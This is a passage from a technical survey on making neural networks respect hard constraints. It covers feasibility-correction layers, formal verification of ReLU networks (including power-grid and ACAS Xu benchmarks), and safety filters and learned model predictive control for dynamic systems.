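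Such steps can fail in the vehicle example. If the constraint is y² ≥ 1, the squared violation inside the obstacle is (1 − y²)², and its slope is −4y(1 − y²). Small steps from y = 0.1 move y towards 1, and small steps from −0.1 move it towards −1. At y = 0 the slope is zero, so the correction doesn't change y, and the vehicle still heads for the middle of the obstacle.

Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on AC optimal power flow, the full dispatch problem, in which nonlinear equations link voltages and power flows. On 100 cases from a 57-bus grid, DC3's solutions had an average cost of 3.82, compared with 3.81 for a conventional solver. In three cases, slight violations let the cost fall below the optimum, by up to 5.5%. DC3 took 0.089 seconds for all 100 cases on a graphics processor and 0.906 seconds on an ordinary processor. The solver would have taken 0.949 seconds even with a separate processor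 for each case. A network trained with a penalty took 0.001 seconds, but its largest equality violation averaged 0.19.

### Stretching a ball onto the permitted set

In *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, Liang, Chen and Low (2024) guarantee permitted outputs for sets with the same topology as a solid ball, meaning that a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) can stretch the ball into the set. Star-shaped sets qualify because a straight permitted path leads from one central point to every other point. The guarantee does not cover the vehicle's two intervals or the circle.

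Before deployment, the designer trains an invertible network Φ to map the ball approximately onto the permitted set for each input. If a prediction y then breaks a constraint, the method does the following:

1. Map the prediction back to z = Φ⁻¹(y).
2. Search for the largest α between 0 and 1 for which Φ(αz) is permitted.
3. Output Φ(αz).

The search uses bisection, which halves the remaining range of α with each check, so 20 checks find α to within about one millionth. It returns only a point it has already found to be permitted, even if Φ maps the ball onto a slightly wrong shape. This requires Φ to map the ball's centre to a permitted point for that input. If Φ stretches some distances much more than others, the correction can move the output a long way, so Φ is also trained to minimise this distortion. Liang and colleagues report that the method satisfied constraints better than existing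 methods and had lower run-time complexity, while its solutions were about as close to optimal. Their tests included AC optimal power flow.

*HoP* (2025) instead builds a one-to-one mapping into the output step. The network produces a point inside a ball, and the mapping sends that point to one in the permitted set.

*Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Optimization* (Liang and Chen, 2025) extends the bisection approach to general compact sets with an interior. If the set is in separate pieces, however, the correction can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the vehicle's correction searches along the line towards the safe point y = 2. A raw output of −1 is permitted and stays the same, but −0.99 moves to 1. If the target is −1, an error of 1 centimetre becomes an error of 2 metres, even though the nearest permitted point to −0.99 is −1.

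### Reducing all violations together

*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) corrects violations of equality and inequality constraints at the same time. An optimiser starts from the raw output and reduces φ, the sum of the squared violations, until it falls below a threshold. The training loss combines the objective value of the corrected output with the squared distance between the raw and corrected outputs.

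Their guarantee assumes that the slope of φ changes at a limited rate L and that φ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If a permitted output exists, this condition is

|∇φ|² ≥ 2μφ for some μ > 0.

It means the slope can be zero only where there is no violation. Each gradient step of size 1/L then multiplies φ by at most 1 − μ/L, so the violation shrinks exponentially.

The vehicle example fails this condition at y = 0, where the slope is zero but the violation is not. Changing the formula for φ can't fix this, for a topological reason. If the condition held for every raw output, the gradient steps would define a continuous map from the whole space onto the permitted set that leaves permitted points unchanged. No such map exists for two separate intervals or for a circle. For these sets, the guarantee can apply only to raw outputs in a limited region, such as those already close to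 one side.

Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on problems with 100 variables and made the constraints non-convex by adding sines and cosines. The table shows the total time for 2,000 cases, solved either in parallel or one after another. The violation is summed over all equalities and averaged over the cases.

| Original constraints | FSNet: equality violation | Parallel: solver / FSNet | One at a time: solver / FSNet |
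|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000093 | 12.7 s / 0.15 s | 471 s / 171 s |
| Quadratic | 0.000097 | 217 s / 0.22 s | 11,169 s / 303 s |
| Limits on vector lengths | 0.000058 | 1,216 s / 0.41 s | 33,766 s / 288 s |

FSNet's inequality violations averaged less than 0.000003. In the last problem, its worst equality violation was 0.0034. The solver satisfied the equalities far more precisely, to about 10⁻¹³. On the last two problems, FSNet found solutions with lower objective values on average, which is possible because a solver for non-convex problems can stop at a local minimum. The solver ran on a conventional processor and FSNet on a graphics processor, which helps most when many cases run in parallel. Nguyen and Donti left DC3 out of this comparison because its Newton steps sometimes diverged.

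*HardNet++* extends HardNet's formula to curved constraints. At each step, it replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current output y and updates

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y).

Here r lists the violations, with a minus sign for values that are too low. J contains the slopes of the constraints, and ε is a positive damping constant. At y = 0.5, the vehicle's y² is 0.25, which is 0.75 too low, and the slope of y² is 1. With ε = 0.3, the step is 0.75/1.3, or about 0.58, which moves the vehicle to about y = 1.08, just clear of the obstacle. At y = 0 the slope is zero, so the vehicle again doesn't move.

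When constraints are curved, HardNet's rule of leaving quantities within their limits unchanged can prevent the output from ever reaching the permitted set. Damping lets the output move more freely. It also ensures that the matrix has an inverse, even when there are more constraints than outputs. The convergence proof assumes the same two conditions as FSNet's, plus a bound on the slopes in J and ε > L/2.

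In the test, a network planned ten steps for a vehicle that had to avoid an elliptical obstacle. The plan had 50 variables and 80 constraints. Each cell in the table gives the average and the largest value over 100 starting positions. The extra cost is relative to a conventional solver.

| Measure | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 1.4% / 18% | 14% / 122% | 25% / 123% |
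| Violation: equations of motion | 0.0013 / 0.058 | 0 / 0 | 0.0085 / 0.209 |
| Violation: limits on commands | 0.00009 / 0.010 | 0.00003 / 0.021 | 0.00027 / 0.109 |
| Violation: obstacle | 0.00004 / 0.006 | 0.00021 / 0.066 | 0.00019 / 0.045 |

HardNet++ had the lowest cost and the smallest worst-case obstacle violation, but its plans did not satisfy the equations of motion exactly, even after 500 correction steps. DC3 satisfied those equations exactly because it uses them to calculate some of the outputs.

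The convergence theorem does not cover this test. The equation linking the vehicle's headings at consecutive time steps is alone enough to make L greater than 2, so the theorem requires ε to be greater than 1, but the test used 0.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the violations did become small. *HardNet++* reports no run times, so the test does not show whether a controller could complete 500 steps before its next command is due.

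## Can a trained network be proved to stay within its limits?

A correction step has to run on every output, and for some feasible sets it can fail. A designer can instead leave the trained network alone and try to prove, once and before deployment, that its outputs never need correcting. For a network F and a domain X of inputs, verification asks whether

F(x) is in C(x) for every x in X.

Testing can find an input that makes a trained network break a limit, but when the inputs vary continuously, no finite number of tests can prove that no such input exists.

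A verifier is a program for determining whether a trained network stays within its limits, and it can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound because it never declares a property true. One that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" whenever the search fails is complete, but it may be unsound because the search can miss a counterexample.

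### Bounds by hand

The two-unit network for generator A computes max(0, d) − max(0, d − 100). For demands from 50 to 180 MW, its output ranges from 50 to 100 MW, so it respects the 100 MW limit. The simplest sound way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can have:

- The first unit is between 50 and 180.
- The second unit is between 0 and 80.
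- Their difference is therefore between 50 − 80 = −30 and 180 − 0 = 180.

These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that A stays below 100 MW. They are loose because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same demand. Output could reach 180 MW only if demand were 180 MW in the first unit and at most 100 MW in the second.

Splitting the domain tightens the bounds. For demands from 50 to 100 MW, the second unit is zero and the bounds are exactly 50 and 100. If we cut the range above 100 MW into pieces of width w, the bounds on each piece are 100 − w and 100 + w. With 80 pieces of 1 MW, interval arithmetic proves that A never exceeds 101 MW. Narrower pieces bring the bound closer to 100, but no finite number of them reaches it, because the limit is active at every demand above 100 MW.

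Keeping each unit's formula solves this problem. When d is above 100 MW, both units are on, so the network computes d − (d − 100), which is exactly 100. An exact proof therefore needs to consider whether each unit is on or off and keep the linear formula that applies in each case.

### One binary variable per unit

A solver can do this automatically. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU unit and h the unit's output, and suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then h = max(0, z) holds exactly when some b, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

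h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

If b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first requires z to be at least zero. If b = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z to be at most zero. For the second unit of the generator network, z is d − 100, l is −50 and u is 80. The first unit is always on, so it needs no binary variable.

The rest of the network is already linear. Finding the largest A is therefore a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. The solver finds a maximum of 100 MW for both values of b. Venzke and colleagues used this method to calculate their worst cases for power grids.

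Verification is difficult because n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them, but Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier *Reluplex* (2017), proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates the constraint is NP-complete. No algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

ReLU networks are hard to verify because they can encode logical formulas. If p, q and r are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then max(0, 1 − p − q − r) is 1 when the clause "p or q or r" is broken and 0 otherwise. A network can add up such units to count the broken clauses of a long formula. It can also detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, because p − max(0, 2p − 1) is zero only at those two values. Checking whether the network can output "no broken clauses" then means checking whether the formula has a solution.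 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses a similar encoding to test verifiers on formulas with known answers.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

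A network with 300 ReLU units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by solving the linear part of the problem first. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), it splits a ReLU unit into on and off cases only when needed, and it could verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

The ACAS Xu benchmark checks ten properties, four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

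Verifiers can now also check rules that compare two inputs, by treating two copies of a network as one larger network. In a new set of 50 monotonicity questions about the ACAS Xu networks, four verifiers found a counterexample every time.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

The fastest current verifiers mostly avoid binary variables. They bound each unit's output between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the network, which keeps track of how units depend on the same input. For a ReLU unit with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line.

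Whether this calculation proves the limit depends on α. For generator A, the lower line with α = 1 shows that the second unit is at least d − 100, so A is at most d − (d − 100) = 100. This proves the limit without splitting. With α = 0, the bound is only A ≤ d, which allows 180 MW.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that developed from this idea. The original method, CROWN, chooses the slopes by a fixed rule, and α-CROWN improves them by gradient descent. β-CROWN also splits units into on and off cases when the bounds are too loose, and GenBaB extends splitting to other nonlinear functions, such as squares. With enough computing time, splitting settles every case.

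The network with a 20 MW spike between its training samples shows why splitting is necessary. The three units that form the spike have large weights of opposite signs, and the straight lines capture their cancellation poorly. Even with the best slopes, the lines guarantee only that A stays below about 1,925 MW. Splitting the demand range at 100, 150, 150.5 and 151 MW, where units switch on, makes the bounds exact and reveals the 20 MW overload.

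### Do accurate networks with easy proofs exist?

The bounds also depend on how the network computes its output. For demands from 50 to 180 MW, a network with one unit,

100 − max(0, 100 − d),

computes the same schedule for generator A. Its unit lies between 0 and 50, so plain interval arithmetic gives exactly 50 to 100 MW.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a version of the universal approximation theorem for interval bounds. For every continuous function f on a compact domain and every tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs in the domain are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A box can be a single point, so the classical theorem is a special case.

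Their construction cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each slice out of local bumps. Interval arithmetic gives bounds for each slice that are off by at most the slice's height. Only the bounds for a few slices near the lowest and highest values of f in the box are off at all, so the total error stays small.

If f touches a fixed limit, the designer first has to shift f slightly inside it to leave a safety margin. A network then exists that is accurate, respects the limit and is easy to verify.

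The theorem does not provide a method for training such a network, and the construction grows exponentially. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid, and proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient construction exists.

The argument uses the task of estimating the lowest and highest outputs of a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. Estimating both to within 1/2 is trivial, because 1/2 is always a close enough guess. Under the assumption, guaranteeing any smaller error is strictly harder than solving an NP-complete problem. If a fast method could convert any network into one with tight interval bounds, a single pass of interval arithmetic on the converted network would solve this task. So the conversion must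 be hard, even for a designer who already has an accurate and robust network.

Some proof methods can't always give exact bounds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives classification problems with only three points on a line for which no ReLU network has a complete interval proof. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that even the tightest method that treats each unit separately can't give exact bounds for certain simple functions of several inputs, whichever ReLU network computes them. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) finds a similar limit for methods that treat all the units in a layer together. Splitting the problem into cases avoids these limits but can take much longer.

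### Training power-grid networks to be verifiable

Giraud and colleagues put the bounds into the training loss. They studied AC optimal power flow on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with two kinds of network:

- A **power network** predicts the output and voltage setting of each generator. A conventional solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state, which balances supply and demand exactly.
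- A **voltage network** predicts the voltage at every bus. Simple formulas then give the currents, line flows and generator outputs, so no solver is necessary.

During training, CROWN calculates an upper limit on how far each quantity could exceed its bounds for any loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. The loss includes the average of these upper limits. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this average also covers inputs between samples.

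The AC equations contain products of voltages and currents, which CROWN has to replace with linear bounds. If x is at least x₀ and y is at least y₀, then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) can't be negative, so

xy ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀.

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. The enclosure becomes tighter as the ranges of x and y shrink, so the researchers first trained the networks to keep voltages and currents within limits and added the bounds on generator output later.

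After training, they used the full method with splitting to search for the smallest upper bound they could prove on the network's violation. They repeatedly halved the range of candidate bounds, trying a smaller one after a proof and a larger one after a counterexample or a timeout. The search stopped after 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid.

The table compares networks trained with and without these bounds. For generator output, it gives the largest violation among 5,000 test cases, then the proved ceiling. The last column gives proved ceilings for generator voltage. All values are in "per unit". A value of 1 means the nominal voltage for voltage, and conventionally 100 MW for power in these test grids.

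| Grid and network | Output, ordinary training: test / proved | Output, bounds in training: test / proved | Voltage, proved: ordinary / bounds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 / 2.37 | 0.00 / 1.31 | 1.09 / 0.02 |
| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 / 68.89 | 0.30 / 0.73 | 3.44 / 0.13 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 / 6.06 | 0.00 / 1.14 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 / 70.98 | 1.48 / 2.32 | 1.32 / 0.38 |
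| 300 buses, power | 0.00 / 29.73 | 0.00 / 16.50 | 2.33 / 0.10 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 / 171.85 | 3.70 / 17.20 | 2.73 / 0.37 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 / 38.86 | 0.00 / 4.11 | 2.83 / 0.09 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 / 3,820 | 0.76 / 4.66 | 53.0 / 0.35 |

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints of these grids, by which they mean that they proved an upper bound on how far each constraint could be violated. That bound was zero only for generator voltages with the power network on the 118-bus grid and for line flows with the voltage network on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network could still put a generator's voltage 0.35 outside its permitted range, whereas grid operators normally keep voltages within a few percent of nominal.

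The true worst case lies between the test maximum and the ceiling. For the 57-bus voltage network, this range was 0.10 to 68.89 with ordinary training and 0.30 to 0.73 with the bounds. The second range is far narrower, but these numbers don't prove that the second network's worst violation is smaller. The same is true of generator output in every row of the table. The ceiling of 3,820 would be 382,000 MW, almost 30 times the nominal load of the whole grid, so it mostly reflects loose bounds.

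The proofs for the power networks also don't cover line flows, because a separate solver calculates those. The power network trained with bounds exceeded a line limit by as much as 1.77 on the 300-bus test cases. The balance between supply and demand is likewise outside the proofs for the voltage networks. On the 793-bus grid, the match with active demand at individual buses averaged 84.9%, down from 89.5% with ordinary training.

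The method's other drawbacks are small. Training took at most 42% longer, and the cost of the predicted schedules stayed within about 4% of the optimum. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp a generator's setting to its limits, whereas they can't set line flows and most voltages directly. But clamping a generator changes the power balance, so another generator has to make up the difference.

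### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in that benchmark. Each property covers only small changes to a single image, so many units stay on or stay off for all of those changes, which makes the proof easier. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the same verifier settled only 123 of 200 cases within the limit of 100 seconds per case. It settled 38 of 60 cases from a benchmark of image classifiers chosen partly because they were hard to verify.

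Power-grid networks were easier to check. In one benchmark, a verifier must determine whether violations of the AC constraints stay below a threshold when the loads vary around a given pattern. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 cases, proving that violations stay below the threshold in 62 and finding a counterexample in six.

Verifiers can also be wrong, since they are complicated programs. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but that benchmark contains few if any cases with counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such answers, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verifiers should eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

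### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers prove a property of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³ under a common rounding rule, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical network but unsound for the one that runs on the hardware.

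For an honestly trained network, the effect of rounding is usually tiny. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a verifier used to prove that small changes to an image don't alter its classification. Murray found false proofs for three ordinary networks, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found none at the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just below 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so a single rounding would hardly matter to a generator with a 100 MW limit.

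Someone who controls the weights can make the effect of rounding much larger. Murray built networks that pass verification and then give wrong outputs because of rounding, as did Szász and colleagues. A proof about a network from an untrusted source therefore needs to account for the arithmetic used to run it.

Murray calculates how far rounding can move any output and requires that much extra margin. His method takes milliseconds per image and lost few proofs on most of the networks he tested. Checking the program code directly is more general but much slower. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the software verifier ESBMC correctly settled 162 of 912 tasks in its basic configuration and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

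### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof is only as useful as the property and input domain the designer chose. If an engineer checks that both generators stay below 100 MW but forgets to check that neither goes below zero, a network with negative outputs can pass. If hot weather reduces generator A's limit to 90 MW, a proof for 100 MW no longer shows that the network keeps generator A within its limit.

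The domain a proof covers can be too small or too large. The proofs of Giraud and colleagues cover loads from 60% to 100% of nominal, so they guarantee nothing at 105%. Within that range, they cover every combination of loads, including some that would almost never occur, such as one town at its peak while its neighbour is at its minimum. A ceiling set by such a combination may be much higher than anything the grid would experience. Excluding unlikely combinations lowers the ceiling, but someone then has to be sure that they can't happen.

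The ACAS Xu properties each concern the network's response at a single moment. Even if all of them held, two aircraft could still collide, because their paths also depend on how they move after each advisory and on the advisories that follow.

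## What keeps a learned controller within limits over time?

A controller may issue many commands a second, and each one changes the state on which the next is based. Even if a network's error is small in every state, the effects of these errors can add up.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a network's error moves a system up to 0.001 units off its intended path at every step, and the system multiplies any deviation it already has by a factor L. The deviation e then satisfies

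e(next) ≤ L × e + 0.001.

If L is 1, the errors add up, and the deviation can reach 10 after 10,000 steps. If L is 0.9, the deviation can never exceed 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, because at that size the system shrinks it by as much in each step as the network's error adds. If L is 1.05, the deviation can pass 10 after only 128 steps.

Errors shrink by themselves in some systems and grow in others. A room that is too warm loses heat faster, while a broom balanced on a hand falls faster the further it tilts. A good controller counteracts this growth by responding to deviations, but it has to respond before the system reaches a limit.

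### Permitted states with no safe command

Suppose a vehicle can brake at up to 5 m/s², so from a speed of v m/s it needs v²/10 metres to stop. At 10 m/s, it needs 10 metres. If it is moving at that speed towards a wall 8 metres away, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a collision. A controller therefore has to avoid some states that break no limit themselves.

A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in the set, some permitted command keeps the system in it. For the vehicle, the states at least v²/10 metres from the wall form such a set. For a fixed controller, the corresponding property is forward invariance. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines a set as forward invariant if every path that starts in the set stays in it.

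Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to find the sequence of commands for the next N steps that minimizes an objective function while respecting every limit. It applies only the first command, then plans again from the new state. An MPC scheme is recursively feasible if the existence of a plan that respects the limits now guarantees that one will exist at the next step.

Planning too short a time ahead can break this property. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that plans only half a second ahead can find a permitted plan when it is 6 metres from the wall, because it would travel only 5 metres. Half a second later, it is 1 metre from the wall and has no permitted plan. The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a control-invariant set, such as the states in which the vehicle is standing still. At the next step, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one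 command that keeps the vehicle stopped.

Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that such simple sets make a robot move slowly, since it must be able to stop by the end of every plan. Larger sets are usually too hard to compute exactly for nonlinear systems, so researchers often approximate them with neural networks. But the guarantee is lost if the learned set is not exactly invariant, even if it contains only safe states. Suppose a learned set for a vehicle leaves out all states with speeds between 4 and 5 m/s. A vehicle that has to brake from 6 m/s must pass through those speeds, so it can't stay in the set.

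### Designing the controller to tolerate the network's error

MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long, so engineers train networks to imitate it. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) add a safety margin to this approach. They choose how much error the MPC must tolerate in every command, tighten its limits to leave room for that error, train a network on its solutions and test whether the network's error stays within the chosen amount.

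The test used a simulated stirred-tank reactor, in which coolant flow controls a chemical reaction. The controller had to hold the temperature and concentration at an operating point from which the reactor would otherwise drift. The coolant flow could range from 0 to 2, and the MPC tolerated an error of 0.0051.

An error in the current command also affects later states, so the MPC tightened its limits more for later steps of the plan. It moved the state limits towards the operating point by 0.22% for the first predicted step and about 27% for the last of the 180. The calculation assumes feedback that shrinks deviations by about 0.4% per step, so the tightening would level off at about 50% however long the plan.

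The researchers solved the MPC problem at 1.6 million states and trained a network with 102 hidden units on the solutions. They simulated the reactor from 34,980 random starting states. A run passed if the network's error stayed within 0.0051 at every step until the reactor was close to the operating point, where a simple controller with its own guarantee could take over. In all, 99.87% of the runs passed.

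Hoeffding's inequality converts this result into a guarantee. For p independent runs, the probability that the observed pass rate differs from the true one by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2pt²).

With 34,980 runs, the probability that the observed pass rate of 99.87% differs from the true rate by more than t = 0.0087 is at most 1%. So with 99% confidence, the true pass rate is at least 99.87% − 0.87% = 99%. Each run counts as one sample because successive states within a run are not independent.

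The complete procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The network then computed each command in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC.

The guarantee allows the network to exceed the error bound in up to 1% of runs. These runs don't necessarily break a limit, but the test can't identify the starting states that lead to them. The percentage also applies only if real starting states have the same distribution as the simulated ones. The MPC's design determines how much error it can tolerate. With an earlier method of tightening the limits, the reactor's MPC could have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no practical training could achieve.

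### An error bound without random tests

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the test after training with an error bound that the designer builds into the training process. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, develop this further. Suppose the network's error at a training sample is at most ε₀. At a distance r from that sample, the MPC's command can have changed by at most its steepest slope times r, and the same is true of the network's command. The error there is therefore at most

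ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂) × r,

where L₁ and L₂ are upper limits on the slopes of the MPC and the network. Limiting the network's slope rules out narrow spikes between samples, like the 20 MW spike in the generator example.

In the main test, the controller set the concentration of one substance flowing into a simulated reactor, and the state consisted of four concentrations. The permitted range was 1.0 to 1.5 moles per litre, and the MPC tolerated an error of 0.05, a tenth of that range. With ε₀ = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, every state had to be within about 0.006 of a sample, which took 6,417,883 samples.

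In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, the network broke no limits, and its largest error was 0.00086. It took an average of 0.59 milliseconds to compute each command, about 35 times less than the MPC. The permitted error was nearly 60 times the largest error observed, so the method reserved a much larger margin than these runs required.

The bound depends on L₁, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from the MPC's slope at 10,000 states. If the MPC is steeper elsewhere, the guarantee may not hold there. The MPC's commands can also change abruptly where a different set of limits becomes active, so the proof requires a nearby sample from the same smooth region, which dense sampling alone doesn't ensure.

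As with the separate loads of a grid, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A second test shows how error growth reduces the permitted range. A simulated drone moved vertically under a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons, and the MPC tolerated an error of 3 newtons. The tightening allowed for deviations growing by 5% per step. By the 29th step, the possible deviation was 9.4 units, so the tightening removed 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the speed range. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest that feedback in the predictions could slow this growth, as it does in the method of Hertneck and colleagues.

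### Correcting each command

A designer can avoid having to bound the network's error by correcting its commands at run time. One common method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the vehicle, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/10,

where d is the distance to the wall. Let u be the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Since d falls at rate v and v changes at rate u, h changes at the rate

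dh/dt = −v − vu/5.

*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* cites Nagumo's theorem, which guarantees invariance from a condition on this rate at the boundary: h must not fall where it is zero. Using only this condition would let the vehicle drive normally until the last moment and then brake as hard as it can. The control barrier function condition also applies inside the safe set. In the linear form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, it requires

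dh/dt ≥ −αh,

with α > 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It always stays at or above its starting value times exp(−αt), so it can't become negative if it starts positive. For a moving vehicle, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5αh/v − 5.

The table shows the result for a speed of 10 m/s and α = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
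| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a distance of 12 metres, the filter replaces it with −4 m/s², but it would leave an output of −4.5 m/s² unchanged.

With several inputs, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the command u closest to the network's command:

minimise |u − u_network|² subject to the barrier condition.

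If the equations of motion are linear in the commands, the filter solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The filter is therefore a projection. HardNet enforced the same kind of condition in its vehicle experiment. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so it would hold even for an untrained network.

A computer holds each command for a short time, but the condition above assumes continuous control. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore uses a discrete-time version. In its linear form, h may lose at most a fraction s of its value in each step. With s = 0.1, a 10-metre margin can shrink to 9 metres in one step, whereas with s = 1 it can shrink to zero, so the filter intervenes much later.

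The main difficulty is finding h. The vehicle's stopping distance follows from a short calculation, but Lunardi and colleagues note that no general method exists for finding h in nonlinear systems. Researchers can train a network to represent h, but they then have to prove that the network satisfies the condition throughout the state space.

A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from finishing its task, as Findeisen and colleagues saw with their drone. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how filters create unintended resting points, endless loops and unbounded paths.

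### Keeping a backup plan

Another kind of filter has a simple backup controller. Before applying the network's command, the filter simulates using that command for one step and then switching to the backup. If the simulated system reaches a known invariant set without breaking a limit, the filter accepts the command. Otherwise, it uses the backup.

For the vehicle, the backup can be full braking. At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the filter lets the network hold that speed for another 0.1 seconds, because the vehicle could still stop in the remaining 11 metres. At 10.5 metres, the same command would leave 9.5 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the filter brakes instead. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the backup needs no proof in advance, because the filter checks it at every step. But long simulations can be too slow for real-time control, and a network that doesn't account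 for safety may trigger the backup often.

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoid designing a separate backup for every state. Their network outputs a complete plan of 10 commands, which a single simulation checks. If the new plan breaks a limit or has a higher cost than the previous plan, the controller continues with the previous one and appends one command from a simple controller proved safe near the goal. Because the cost falls at every step, the system also converges to its goal.

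In a test of this method, a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables had to avoid a wall. The network had about a million parameters and learned from 9.6 million solved cases. Without the check, only 84.8% of simulations stayed within the limits. In one example, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, but the quadcopter later crashed into the wall. With the check, every simulation was safe, and the controller used the previous plan in only about 8% of steps. The network and the check together took 0.2 milliseconds, about four orders of magnitude less than solving the MPC problem.

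Lunardi and colleagues use a similar idea to make learned safe sets useful even when they are not invariant. Their controllers require the plan to enter the learned set at some step, not necessarily the last. If the controller later fails to find a new plan, it follows the old one into the set and then stops the robot. This works if the robot can stop safely from every state in the set, which is a weaker requirement than invariance. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their methods broke fewer limits than existing methods did.

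### Why stability is hardest to guarantee near the goal

Controllers often have to bring a system to an equilibrium, a state where it stays at rest. Engineers use a Lyapunov function V to prove that the system approaches this state. V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For example, if dx/dt = −x, then V = x² falls at the rate 2x², and x approaches zero.

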